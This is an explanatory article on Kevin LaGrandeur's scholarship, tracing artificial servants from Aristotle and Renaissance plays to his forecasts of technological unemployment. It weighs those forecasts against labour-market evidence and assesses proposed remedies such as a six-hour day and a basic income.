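# Kevin LaGrandeur on technological unemployment and how society should respond

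## From artificial servants in literature to the future of work

Kevin LaGrandeur, a scholar of literature and technology who is now emeritus at the New York Institute of Technology (NYIT), argues that intelligent machines are taking over human work faster than economies can replace it. Job loss of this kind, whether caused by machines or software, is called technological unemployment, a phrase John Maynard Keynes made current in 1930. Creative destruction, a term Joseph Schumpeter made famous in 1942, is the process in which new technology destroys old jobs and industries while creating new ones. Whether creative destruction leads to technological unemployment depends on how quickly the new work appears. Displaced workers go through a few bad years and then find other work if it arrives quickly enough, but many never find any if it arrives too slowly or is work they cannot do.

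LaGrandeur came to technological unemployment through his work on Renaissance plays about magicians, and that work shapes his writing on the subject. Most people who write about it come from economics or engineering.

### Career and works

LaGrandeur earned bachelor's degrees in English and economics at the University of California, Davis, and a doctorate at Irvine in 1992, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile, *Professor Kevin LaGrandeur*. After some years at Hofstra University, LaGrandeur moved to NYIT in 1999 and directed its technical writing programs from 2000 to 2016. LaGrandeur is a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that is broadly hopeful about what technology can do for democratic societies. LaGrandeur's formal training in economics ended with the bachelor's degree, so the work on labor markets mostly relies on other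 people's data.

LaGrandeur has written about dangerous artificial servants since at least 1999, when he published *The Talking Brass Head as a Symbol of Dangerous Knowledge*, an article on stage magic. His main statement of the theme is "The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave", published in Science Fiction Studies in July 2011. His book *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* followed in January 2013 and received an honorable mention for a science fiction studies prize the next year. He turned to the subject of jobs in March 2017, publishing a USA Today column titled "Surviving the invasion of the job-snatchers" and a volume of essays co-edited with the sociologist James Hughes, who directs the IEET. LaGrandeur and Hughes also co-wrote the volume's opening chapter, which is available in its published form and as a free early draft. Interviews from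 the same period and a later IEET talk give more detail on his position.

### Aristotle's self-moving tools

The literary argument begins with a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* (book I, chapter 4) that defines a slave by dividing tools into lifeless and living ones. A ship's steersman has a lifeless tool, the rudder, and a living one, the lookout. Aristotle counts every assistant as a living tool, and a slave as a living tool that somebody owns. He then imagines tools that do their own work, on command or by anticipating what the job requires, like the moving statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus and the wheeled tripods that the god Hephaestus builds in the *Iliad*. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the harp by themselves, he writes, "managers would not need subordinates and masters would not need slaves" (translation quoted in the journal article *Did the Greeks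 Believe in Their Robots?*).

Aristotle may have meant this as a reductio ad absurdum, arguing that slavery has to stay because tools will obviously never move themselves. Or he may have thought such tools possible. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* defends the second reading with some good details. Homer's tripods run on golden wheels, and Hephaestus is still riveting on their handles. This looks like engineering, since a god using enchantment could have made the tripods walk on their feet. Elsewhere, Aristotle reports the comic writer Philippus's explanation that quicksilver moved the statues of Daedalus, and he compares a developing embryo to a self-moving puppet theater. But Palaiphatos, a contemporary of Aristotle, denied that a statue could walk, and Sylvia Berryman, who studies ancient mechanics, attributes Homer's marvels to divine intervention rather than mechanics.

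LaGrandeur takes the hopeful view. In *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today* (2013), a summary of the book for the IEET, LaGrandeur describes Aristotle as reflecting on how much better life would be for the Greeks and their slaves if looms and instruments understood orders. This is warmer than the original Greek passage, which mentions only what masters and managers would need and comes in the middle of a defense of slavery.

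The rest of the argument depends mostly on Aristotle's definition of a slave as whatever does a slave's job. Under that definition, a loom, a spirit, or a group of spirits acting together could be a slave. Aristotle also treats the slave as a living part of the master that is separate from the master's body. LaGrandeur draws from this the idea of the servant as a prosthesis that extends the master's will beyond the master's own reach.

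Aristotle's word "subordinates" matters for the later question about jobs, because self-moving tools would remove the need for hired workers as well as slaves. He does not ask what the weavers would then live on. The answer depends on who owns the shuttle and on whether people have any claim to an income apart from their work, which is roughly where the argument about basic income starts.

### Servants stronger than their makers

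"Artificial slave" is LaGrandeur's term for a servant, such as a golem, android or robot, built to do its maker's work. His 2013 book traces the figure from Homer and Aristotle to the plays of Shakespeare's time. Some of the strangest evidence comes from people who thought they could make such a servant.

A revised excerpt from the book, *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* (2014), collects the recipes. The earliest for a homunculus, a small artificial human, is in *The Book of the Cow*, a magical text from late antiquity or the early Middle Ages. The maker mixes human sperm with a phosphorescent stone, implants the mixture in a cow or a sheep, and feeds blood to the creature that is born. After a year of care, it will report on distant events. The maker can also cut it open alive and rub its fluids on their own feet to walk on water. The sixteenth-century physician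 Paracelsus's method was to seal semen in warm horse dung for forty days, then feed the result on human blood for forty weeks. He credited such beings with great strength and knowledge of hidden things, and wrote of putting them to use.

The golem, a figure of earth that a rabbi brings to life, changed in a similar way. It entered Jewish commentary in the late twelfth century as proof of its maker's holiness and wisdom. By the sixteenth century it had become a servant, and LaGrandeur cites a manuscript from that period in which Samuel the Pious travels through Germany and France attended by a golem. The golem is very strong, because it draws on the forces of the earth, and it is mute. Several Kabbalists held that speech cannot exist without reason, so its muteness placed it below human beings.

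In each case the servant exceeds its maker in some power but ranks below its maker in law and theology, which was convenient for the maker. Paracelsus's contemporary Cornelius Agrippa classed homunculi with automata, as things without souls. LaGrandeur compares this with the arguments of Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and others at the time, who wanted to force American Indians into servitude and claimed that they could not reason properly. But William of Auvergne, in the thirteenth century, thought it wrong to create any animal merely to kill it for another purpose, and Alonso Tostado worried that a living homunculus would need a rational soul and that its maker would be trying to force God to supply one.

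The servants could threaten their makers despite their low rank. According to the summary in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (2011), LaGrandeur's central claim is that these stories combine "the joy of self-enhancement" with an anxiety about self-displacement, the fear that a servant made to extend its maker's powers will take its maker's place. Both feelings arise because a servant clever enough to act for its master must have some power to act, and that power no longer belongs wholly to the master.

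In Robert Greene's play *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay* (c. 1589), Bacon makes a talking brass head that is supposed to put a wall around all of England and answer hard questions in mathematics and philosophy. After years of work, the friar falls asleep, the head speaks while a foolish servant keeps watch, and it is destroyed before Bacon can ask it anything. In *Do Medieval and Renaissance Androids Presage the Posthuman?* (2010), LaGrandeur finds that every maker in the fiction he examines risks losing control of what they have made.

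### The Tempest as a network of servants

The book's boldest reading is of Shakespeare's *The Tempest* (c. 1610–11), a play with no android. Prospero, the deposed Duke of Milan, lives on an island with his daughter and his library, and relies on unwilling servants. The spirit Ariel owes him service for freeing him from a tree, and commands lesser spirits. Caliban, who says he inherited the island, fetches wood.

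In LaGrandeur's account, Prospero uses his learning to join the spirits, the living things on the island and the weather into one intelligent network, a kind of machine for getting what he wants. He gives his orders to Ariel instead of controlling each part himself, and Ariel makes sure that the storm rises, the ship's passengers scatter and the right people fall asleep. LaGrandeur calls this a "user interface" and compares Ariel to HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ariel also fits Aristotle's description of a slave as a living part of the master, separate from the master's body.

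So far this is self-enhancement, since it lets Prospero, an exile with no army, bring all his old enemies ashore in an afternoon. But it also displaces his power into his books and servants, and keeping control of them takes much of his attention. Ariel asks for freedom in their first conversation on stage, and Prospero has to respond with threats and a promised release date. Caliban recruits two drunks to murder Prospero and tells them to seize the books first, correctly seeing that Prospero can't command a single spirit without them. Prospero interrupts a wedding entertainment when he remembers the plot, defeats it, and then frees Ariel and gives up magic. LaGrandeur's book links that renunciation to Prospero's understanding of the system's dangers.

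Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus* has the opposite outcome, which LaGrandeur discusses in a chapter titled "Losing Control of the Apparatus". Faustus conjures the devil Mephistopheles to gain access to a network of demons, never understands what the network is, and ends up as its property. For LaGrandeur, Prospero differs from Faustus in knowing that the servants are dangerous.

The reading explains much of Prospero's anxiety, but it stretches the word "artificial" a long way. Prospero did not make Ariel or Caliban, who were on the island before him. He only arranged for them to serve him. Mephistopheles tells Faustus that he came of his own accord, hoping to gain a soul, which is hard to reconcile with treating him as a component. LaGrandeur can reply that Aristotle's definition is based on function. But then the pattern covers any master who relies on capable subordinates, including human ones,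 and it is evidence about delegation in general more than about machines.

### From cybernetics to the workplace

The 2011 article extends the pattern to the twentieth century. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and colleagues developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, after the Second World War. In an excerpt that the IEET posted, *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (2012), LaGrandeur follows the historian Timothy Lenoir in describing the field as an attempt to gain control in a chaotic postwar world. This ambition resembles Prospero's and raises the same worry. LaGrandeur points to a New York Times article of May 2009 about scientists who wondered, some of them happily, whether computer networks might begin to organize and copy themselves and then surpass people.

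LaGrandeur expected the trouble to come from the armed forces. Drawing on P. W. Singer and Armin Krishnan's work on military robotics, LaGrandeur argued that a truly intelligent servant would most likely come out of the search for automated weapons, because the military paid for most AI research, had a motive in recent wars and already had the contractors. That forecast has not held up well. Commercial companies built the most capable systems now in use, and much of their use is for office work and programming.

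In the slides for a 2013 talk, *The Ethical and Social Ramifications of Rossler's Blueprint for Making Benevolent Robots*, LaGrandeur cited as a warning an automated South African anti-aircraft gun that killed nine friendly soldiers in 2007. The gun had no aims of its own, so the accident supports the worry about handing control to machines but does little to support the idea that they might revolt. LaGrandeur also discussed the scientist Otto Rössler's proposal to give a machine an attachment to one person, much as an infant bonds with its mother. LaGrandeur liked the goal but thought the method would produce an imitation of benevolence at best.

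The link between these stories and jobs is less direct than it looks. In the stories, the servant endangers the master who made it and gave it orders. In a labor market, the machine's owner usually does well, and the machine displaces another servant, a worker who never asked for it. LaGrandeur later turns to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel on how masters come to depend on those who serve them, which helps explain the master's risk more than the worker's. Wiener had discussed the two subjects together long before. The preface to his *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), a book on cybernetics and religion, treats unemployment from automation as an existing problem.

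LaGrandeur's fullest treatment of that problem is the volume co-edited with Hughes, *Surviving the Machine Age* (2017), a short book of ten chapters whose authors disagree. The editors' opening chapter surveys the scale of displacement and then, as the book's contents list shows, considers shorter working hours, a basic income guarantee, and small fees on companies that would fund small payments to the public. Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, relies almost entirely on that measure and wants it to be unconditional. Yvonne Stevens and Gary Marchant, who work on law and technology, review a wider range of government policies, including mandated employment, public job creation, work sharing, retraining and "employment impact statements". The philosopher John Danaher is less interested in saving jobs than in how people with longer lives and no work might flourish, and proposes a utopia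 built around games. Robin Hanson, an economist, describes a future in which software copies of human brains do the work and ordinary people live on whatever they own. LaGrandeur's own proposals are in the opening chapter, the column and the talks.

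## Why LaGrandeur expects machines to displace workers

In an early draft of their chapter *Robots and Unemployment in the Early Twenty-First Century*, written in 2016, LaGrandeur and Hughes argue that machines may cause mass unemployment in the next couple of decades. They grant that people have predicted this for two hundred years and have so far been wrong. Factory jobs opened as farm work declined, and office and service jobs opened as factory work declined.

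### The argument of the opening chapter

LaGrandeur and Hughes count four industrial revolutions: steam, then electricity and the assembly line, then computers, and now networks of robots and AI systems that work together. The earlier revolutions mainly displaced manual workers. They expect this one to reach middle-class and highly paid professional work as well, and think it has already started to. Their examples include an Australian robot designed to lay 1,000 bricks an hour, chatbots that answer customers on Twitter, trading algorithms that put commodities traders out of work, and Wordsmith, a program that wrote 1,000 stories a month for the Associated Press, mostly about finance.

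Some of these examples show new output more than lost work. Wordsmith produced about fourteen times as many stories as the agency's staff had written by hand, so the staff had been writing about seventy a month, and most of Wordsmith's thousand monthly stories were ones that nobody used to write.

Although professionals are now exposed, LaGrandeur and Hughes think low-paid workers will lose their jobs first, because more of their work is manual, repetitive or numerical. Jobs that call for creative solutions or for managing people are safer for now. Offshoring and the shift from manufacturing to services have also hurt low-paid workers, so automation widens an already growing gap between rich and poor. Unions once helped workers win better conditions from the owners of automated industries, but American unions have shrunk, and LaGrandeur and Hughes think workers are now about as powerless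 as they were 120 years ago. They fear a return to the violence of the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of fast industrial growth and great fortunes in America. They see Britain's vote to leave the European Union as an early symptom.

All of this concerns the short run. In the long run, they write, industrial revolutions "spawn a lot of new jobs", and they hope this one will too, perhaps through brain implants that help people work with machines. In his USA Today column, summarized in NYIT's *Kevin LaGrandeur on Surviving the Rise of Machines* (2017), LaGrandeur likewise argued that mass technological unemployment is a real possibility in the short term, but that productivity gains should eventually bring cheaper goods, economic growth and more jobs.

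This division helps LaGrandeur's argument withstand the most common objection, that technology won't reduce the number of jobs. Rob Atkinson, who runs a technology policy think tank, predicted in *Technology may disrupt occupations, but it won't kill jobs* (2016) that unemployment in 2040 would be about what it was when he wrote. He quotes a US Secretary of Labor who was already asking in 1927 whether machines were creating "a permanent jobless class". But Atkinson's prediction could be correct even if LaGrandeur is right about the years before 2040. James Clark, another contributor to the 2017 book, points out that the people who lose jobs in these upheavals are not the ones who get the new jobs, a point Claudio Gutierrez highlights in a review of the book. For example, a fifty-year-old bricklayer gains little from an opening for a software tester in another state.

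LaGrandeur and Hughes separate the short run from the long run but never say when the short run ends, which is a weakness. A few years without much job loss therefore can't be evidence against their forecast, and it is harder to test than the forecasts they cite.

### Whole jobs or single tasks

LaGrandeur and Hughes weigh two estimates of the share of American jobs that machines could take over. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, estimated almost half. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 9% in a working paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

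Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to recognize what the automatable ones had in common, such as little need for originality, persuasion or fine handwork. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they counted everyone in an occupation that scored above 70% as at high risk. Arntz and colleagues instead scored each worker separately, using a survey that asked individual workers what they did on the job.

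Bookkeeping clerks are an example of the difference. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% probability of automation, which put all of its workers in the high-risk group. But only 24% of the clerks surveyed did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The rest did some work with other people, such as sorting out a disputed invoice with a colleague. That contact lowers a clerk's probability of automation, and a clerk below 70% is not in the high-risk group.

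Neither estimate is a forecast of unemployment. The lower one may understate job losses, because software can eliminate jobs even when it can't do the whole of any one job. Suppose an office has ten clerks who each spend 70% of their time entering invoices and 30% talking to suppliers. If software enters the invoices, three clerks could do all the talking. The other seven jobs may go, unless cheaper bookkeeping brings in more business or the firm finds the clerks other work. The higher estimate covers what computers could do, but many firms won't find it worthwhile to buy and install them.

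LaGrandeur and Hughes lean toward the higher figure without explaining what is wrong with the lower one. They do report some contrary evidence. According to a German engineering trade group, the country's car industry employed 13% more people in 2015 than in 2010, while its stock of robots grew by 17%. But they then refer to a "preponderance of pessimism" among the experts. Part of that pessimism came from two business forecasts whose deadlines have now passed.

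### Two forecasts for 2025

Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted in 2014 that software, robots and smart machines would replace a third of US jobs, or roughly fifty million, by 2025. But American employers had over fifteen million more people on their payrolls at the end of 2025 than when Gartner made the forecast. Unemployment was 4.5% in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

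Although a rising total could hide a great deal of replacement if new jobs appeared as fast as old ones went, there is little sign of replacement on Gartner's scale, which works out at more than four million jobs a year. Fortune's commentary *The AI efficiency illusion* (2025) reports that companies cited AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 up to November, and puts the real number of losses influenced by automation at above 150,000. Even the higher figure is about a thirtieth of Gartner's yearly rate. Some of those cuts may also have had little to do with what AI could do. A later Fortune commentary (2026) describes the supposed AI layoffs as made, at best, in anticipation that AI would replace workers.

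LaGrandeur and Hughes misreport the other forecast. They write that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected demand for human labor to fall by an average of 16% across the OECD within ten years, with some of the largest effects in China, which is not an OECD member. BCG's actual forecast, announced in February 2015, was that factory labor costs in the 25 largest goods-exporting countries would be 16% lower in 2025 than they would have been without wider use of robots. That forecast is hard to check because nobody can observe what costs would have been otherwise. The version in the draft was wrong, since the share of working-age people with jobs in OECD countries rose from about 66% in 2015 to about 70% in 2024.

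### Poor households and labor violence

The draft also misinterprets a figure on inequality. It cites a Harvard housing report which found that households earning $25,000 or less made up 45% of the net growth in US households over the previous ten years. LaGrandeur and Hughes infer that almost half of all new households are below the poverty line. But the poverty line depends on household size. The 2016 federal guideline was $11,880 for a person living alone and $24,300 for a family of four, so a single person on $25,000 had more than twice the poverty-level income, and only a household of five or more would have been poor on that amount. Net growth is also not a count of new households, because an existing household joins the low-income group when its income falls below $25,000. The figure does suggest that low-income households were growing in number, but it isn't evidence that machines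 were the cause.

Who gains from automation depends heavily on who owns the machines. Gutierrez complains that most of the book's contributors treat private ownership as natural and write about workers as "others". LaGrandeur and Hughes name property and ownership as part of a deeper problem, but leave that discussion to later chapters.

Their history of unrest is also shaky. They list four outbreaks of violence as products of the same situation, but only the first was mainly about machines. The Luddites broke knitting frames, cloth-finishing machines and power looms in England in the 1810s. The Haymarket riot, in Chicago in 1886, grew out of a national strike for an eight-hour day. Police killed strikers outside the McCormick reaper works, and the next day someone threw a bomb at officers who were breaking up the protest rally. Machines were part of the background, since McCormick had recently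 installed molding machines that let it get rid of its unionized iron molders. In the Colorado Labor Wars of 1903 and 1904, miners and mill workers fought employers and the state militia over the eight-hour day and the right to belong to a union. In Everett, Washington, in 1916, shingle workers were on strike to restore an earlier wage when gunfire broke out between a sheriff's posse and a boatload of union supporters from Seattle.

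The three American conflicts were about hours, wages and union rights, which matters for the claim that weak unions make unrest more likely. LaGrandeur and Hughes credit unions with ending the violence, but in Colorado and Everett much of it came from employers and officials trying to keep unions out. Weaker unions could mean fewer clashes of that kind. If the British referendum is a good example of modern unrest, displaced workers may be more likely to express their anger by voting, although people had many other reasons for voting to leave.

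### Machines or foreign workers

LaGrandeur's column appeared in March 2017, when President Trump was promising to stop companies from sending jobs abroad. LaGrandeur argued that robots and computers threatened American jobs more than foreign workers did, and that "outmoded protectionism" could not meet the challenge.

Some support came later that month, when the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that adding one robot per thousand workers put as many as six people out of work and cut wages by up to 0.75%. The New York Times, excerpted in Slashdot's *Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs*, said their paper appeared to be the first study to measure large, direct harm from robots.

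But even if robots do harm, they don't necessarily do more harm than trade. An undated article from the robotics engineering department at WPI, a technical university in Massachusetts, attributes more of the factory jobs lost over fifteen years to recessions, offshoring and a shrinking share of world exports than to robots. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist quoted by the Watson Institute (2017) at Brown University, thought that automation and trade with China had together pushed down employment and wages in industries that compete with imports. If he is right, it makes little sense to rank the two. The chapter is more careful than the column on this point, because it treats offshoring as a separate cause of job losses, which automation makes worse. LaGrandeur's argument is stronger when it concerns the future, because a tariff on imported goods doesn't stop an insurance company from replacing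 its clerks with software.

### Career advice and the evidence so far

LaGrandeur gave practical advice in an interview with Emerj, which publishes research on AI for business leaders. Work that depends on rich personal contact, such as nursing, teaching, the clergy and consultative sales, should be hard to automate in the short term. Checkout clerks, bank tellers and telephone salespeople are at greater risk because their contact with people is more repetitive. Managing across teams is safer than specializing, so someone who keeps designers and product staff working well together has more job security than a front-line designer, developer or even engineer. LaGrandeur therefore recommends "advancing sideways", which means taking existing skills into new projects and teams to learn how more of the company works.

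In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal found little evidence of significant job losses from AI since then. Unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of firms use AI. Only 5% report any effect on employment, and gains are as common as losses.

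The clearest warning sign is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose 2011 book with Andrew McAfee is one of LaGrandeur and Hughes's sources, studied payroll records with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment had fallen since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, notably software developers and customer service representatives. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

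AI may not explain all of this. The models of 2022 could do very little, and the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, months before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for other causes, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. By then the models were much better and more firms were using them, which makes AI a more plausible cause.

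These results fit poorly with the claim that the lowest paid go first. Young workers lost ground both in customer service, which is often badly paid, and in software development, which is not, while their older colleagues kept their jobs. So far experience seems to matter more than pay. This favors LaGrandeur's advice to move between teams, which is a way to gain the kind of experience that seems to protect people. But a graduate who can't get a first job can't follow that advice. The warning about front-line developers also looks too simple, because online postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026.

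Human resources executives say the effects of AI appear more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. This displacement is easy to miss because employers don't announce the jobs they decide not to create.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier. Hiring was weak, and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. The low rate therefore partly reflects a labor force that is barely growing. But there is no sign that large numbers of displaced workers have given up looking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.5 million people outside the labor force who wanted a job, 547,000 fewer than in October,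 and only 328,000 who had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them. Ten years after LaGrandeur and Hughes wrote their draft, the mass unemployment they feared has not arrived, although most firms have only begun to use the technology most likely to cause it.

### LaGrandeur's later papers

LaGrandeur has since written about AI more broadly, in the journal AI and Ethics and elsewhere, and still expects it to threaten jobs. LaGrandeur (2020), in *How safe is our reliance on AI, and should we regulate it?*, warns that industry's growing use of AI endangers "human employment and social stability". The paper offers no new employment data, but it points out that companies also use AI to screen applications and conduct interviews, so software helps determine who gets the remaining jobs. LaGrandeur also finds the distinction between short-run and long-run effects in Norbert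 Wiener, who feared that automation would cause extreme social disruption but thought the problem of jobs would eventually work itself out. Wiener was more worried about letting machines make important decisions, as is LaGrandeur in this paper, which is mostly about regulation. The summary of a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Hype is More Dangerous Than You Think*, also emphasizes over-reliance and the need for rules.

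The same journal published LaGrandeur's short paper "The Consequences of AI Hype" in a collection on the ethics of exaggerating what AI can do. Tania Duarte, who helped edit the collection, introduces it in *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype* (2024). She mentions an overview with case studies on self-driving cars, law and worker displacement, which is probably LaGrandeur's paper. Hype could well displace workers, since an employer who believes a sales pitch may lay people off before the software can do their jobs. This would add a cause to the 2017 diagnosis without changing the rest of it. It would also be a reason to distrust the evidence from Gartner and BCG in the 2017 chapter, because both sell advice to companies deciding whether to buy new technology.

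## Shorter hours, basic income and payment for data

In *Robots and Unemployment in the Early Twenty-First Century*, the early draft of their chapter, LaGrandeur and Hughes propose four short-term remedies: a six-hour working day, a Basic Income Guarantee, small fees on internet companies, and cheaper technology for poor people and poor regions. LaGrandeur also argued for the first three in his USA Today column. NYIT quotes him as saying that the worst effects of technological unemployment would need "radically new approaches to economic policy". Most of the trials that he and Hughes relied on were just starting or still being planned in 2016, and most have since finished.

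### A six-hour day

If everyone works fewer hours, employers should need more people to do the same work. LaGrandeur and Hughes want a maximum of 30 hours a week and think it would cost little, because rested people get more done. Their main example, taken from Alderman's New York Times article *In Sweden, an experiment turns shorter workdays into bigger gains* (2016), is an orthopedics unit at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg. The unit moved 89 nurses and doctors to a six-hour day and hired 15 more people, at a cost of about $123,000 a month. It then performed 20% more operations.

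Before the change, 89 people working eight hours supplied 712 staff-hours a day. Afterwards, 104 people working six hours supplied 624, about 12% fewer. Replacing all the lost hours would have taken 30 new people, but the hospital hired only 15. If 12% fewer hours yielded 20% more operations, output per hour rose by about 37%. At that rate, the unit could have done its old number of operations with 87 people on six-hour days, two fewer than it started with. The 15 new jobs depended on the hospital having a long waiting list and choosing to treat more patients, so a workplace with no backlog, such as an insurance office, would have had no reason to hire.

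LaGrandeur and Hughes count higher productivity and extra jobs as benefits of shorter hours, but the more productivity rises, the fewer jobs shorter hours create. Maria Brath, who runs a Stockholm start-up with 20 employees, told Alderman that she had expected a six-hour day to force her to hire more people. It didn't, because everyone worked more efficiently.

Rest may also explain less of the Sahlgrenska result than it seems to. Gyllensten, Andersson and Muller (2017), in *Experiences of reduced work hours for nurses and assistant nurses*, interviewed 11 staff at an unnamed Swedish orthopedic department that is very probably the same one. Staff there still worked eight hours on one day a week, so the figure of 624 is a little low. The department had also abolished lunch breaks, gone from two shifts to three, and kept more operating theaters open for longer each day. Previously, a nurse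 would take over in the middle of an operation while a colleague ate lunch, learn where everything stood, and hand back 45 minutes later. Ending these handovers saves time however tired the staff are. The nurses thought shorter hours were well worth losing the lunch break, although some got very hungry.

The project missed its productivity targets in its first term, according to The Local's *More six-hour work days for Swedish hospital* (2016). The hospital extended it for a year anyway, partly because recruiting had become much easier. But Sweden was short of nurses, so some of the recruits probably left other hospitals, and a displaced bookkeeper would not have been qualified to apply.

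Gothenburg's other well-known trial did create jobs, and the city paid for them. About 70 assistant nurses at the Svartedalen care home worked six-hour days on full pay for 23 months, and 17 extra nurses covered the missing hours, according to the BBC's *What really happened when Swedes tried six-hour days?* The home needed the extra nurses because residents need somebody there at all hours, however efficiently the staff work. The staff took less sick leave and organized 85% more activities for residents. The trial cost about $1.3 million, or roughly $76,000 for each added job, and Daniel Bernmar, the Left Party councillor who championed it, conceded that it would be too expensive for the whole city. Maria Rydén, a councillor who opposed it, complained in The Day's *The Swedish six-hour workday could help you live longer* that sick leave had improved by only 4.7% for so much money. The trial's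 results look better when compared with nurses who stayed on eight-hour days, whose sick days rose by more than 60%.

LaGrandeur and Hughes admit that shorter days have failed at some employers, but they blame inconsistency, or resentment among workers left out. Alderman, their own source, reports that the northern town of Kiruna dropped a six-hour day for 250 municipal employees after 16 years because of high expenses as well as resentment.

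They want shorter hours for everyone, so changes in national law are better evidence than single workplaces. Kolsrud (2024), in *Effekter av kortare arbetstid på BNP, sysselsättning, produktivitet och hälsa*, a review for a Swedish government economics institute, found no large job-sharing effect. When the legal week shrinks, employers often give existing staff more overtime, which is cheaper than recruiting and training. France cut its week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982 and raised the minimum wage to protect full-time incomes, and fewer people had jobs afterwards. Quebec went from 44 hours to 40 without adjusting pay. Employment there stayed flat for men and rose slightly for women, which implies that total employment grew by less than 0.05% for each 1% cut in hours. If that ratio held for a cut from 40 hours to 30, which is much larger than any of these, employment would grow by little more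 than 1%. Kolsrud also concludes that people may produce more per hour in a shorter week, but not enough to make up for the lost hours.

*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, by Fan, Schor and colleagues, reports the largest recent trial of shorter hours. The trial followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries through six months of a four-day week on full pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved. A comparison group showed no such changes, but it had only 285 employees, and the results were self-reported.

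Armitage, Souter and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, describe the usual model as "100–80–100", in which employees produce all of the output in 80% of the hours for all of the pay. An employer that achieves this has no work left over for anyone else. Some organizations do this partly by automating common tasks, so a shorter week can speed up the displacement it is supposed to offset. A shorter week is a good way for people who have jobs to take some of the gains from machines as free time, but it does much less for people who have lost their jobs.

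### A basic income in place of welfare

In *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?*, Hughes (2014) asked how people would eat if robots took most of their jobs. He wrote that the more or less obvious answer was to redistribute society's wealth to support everyone as a citizen's right. In the 2017 chapter's version, a regular, unconditional payment would replace existing welfare programs, including unemployment insurance, welfare payments and food stamps.

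LaGrandeur and Hughes trace the idea of a basic income to Thomas Paine's proposal in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) for a single payment of fifteen pounds to everyone who reached adulthood. Paine also wanted to pay everyone over fifty ten pounds a year, which is closer to a basic income. He thought landowners owed the money because private property had deprived everyone else of a share in the earth. LaGrandeur and Hughes could have used this argument but didn't.

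LaGrandeur and Hughes argue for a basic income on practical grounds. Someone who gives up $800 a month in benefits for a job paying $900 works all month for an extra $100. With a basic income, that person would keep both the payment and the wages, less tax, and could afford to train for better work. LaGrandeur and Hughes doubt that recipients would sit at home watching television, since the payment would cover only necessities and many American retirees work despite having Social Security. They also expect savings, because nobody would have to check whether recipients deserved the money. Those savings would be modest. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, calculated in 2012 that at least nine-tenths of federal spending on the main programs for low-income Americans reached the recipients.

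LaGrandeur and Hughes say in their draft that Finland was implementing such a system in 2016, but Finland only ran a trial, which began in January 2017. The social insurance agency, Kela, picked 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 at random and paid them €560 a month for two years, whether or not they found work. The amount matched the basic unemployment benefit after tax. In the first year, recipients worked about as much as other unemployed people. From November 2017 to October 2018 they averaged 78 days of work, six more than the comparison group, but the government had tightened the rules for ordinary claimants in January 2018, which makes the difference hard to interpret. Recipients also reported greater life satisfaction, although most people didn't answer the survey.

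LaGrandeur and Hughes also write that the Dutch government would pay everyone in its experiment about $870 a month. In fact, the Dutch cities tested looser rules for people already receiving social assistance.

The nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen gave 122 people in Germany €1,200 a month for three years, and economists at the research institute DIW Berlin helped compare them with about 1,580 people who did not get the money. The results, published in April 2025, showed that both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average and that recipients were more likely to change jobs or take up further education. This fits what LaGrandeur and Hughes hoped for, but the trial included only people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had middling incomes.

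American results are less encouraging. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. In the first results, from 2024, the people who received $1,000 were two percentage points less likely to work than the others and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Those reductions are small, but Vivalt and colleagues also found no clear overall increase in education or training, which matters more for a policy meant to help people retrain.

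None of these trials took away a larger benefit to make room for the payment, so they can't show who would lose from the chapter's plan. Newly displaced workers probably would. Unemployment insurance of $450 a week, close to the American average, comes to about $1,950 a month, and replacing it with the $870 a month in the draft's Dutch example would cut a worker's support by more than half. Most states stop paying after 26 weeks, but the basic income would still take more than thirteen months from the layoff to add up to as much. Large families could lose too, because food stamps rise with household size and LaGrandeur and Hughes don't say whether children would get a payment.

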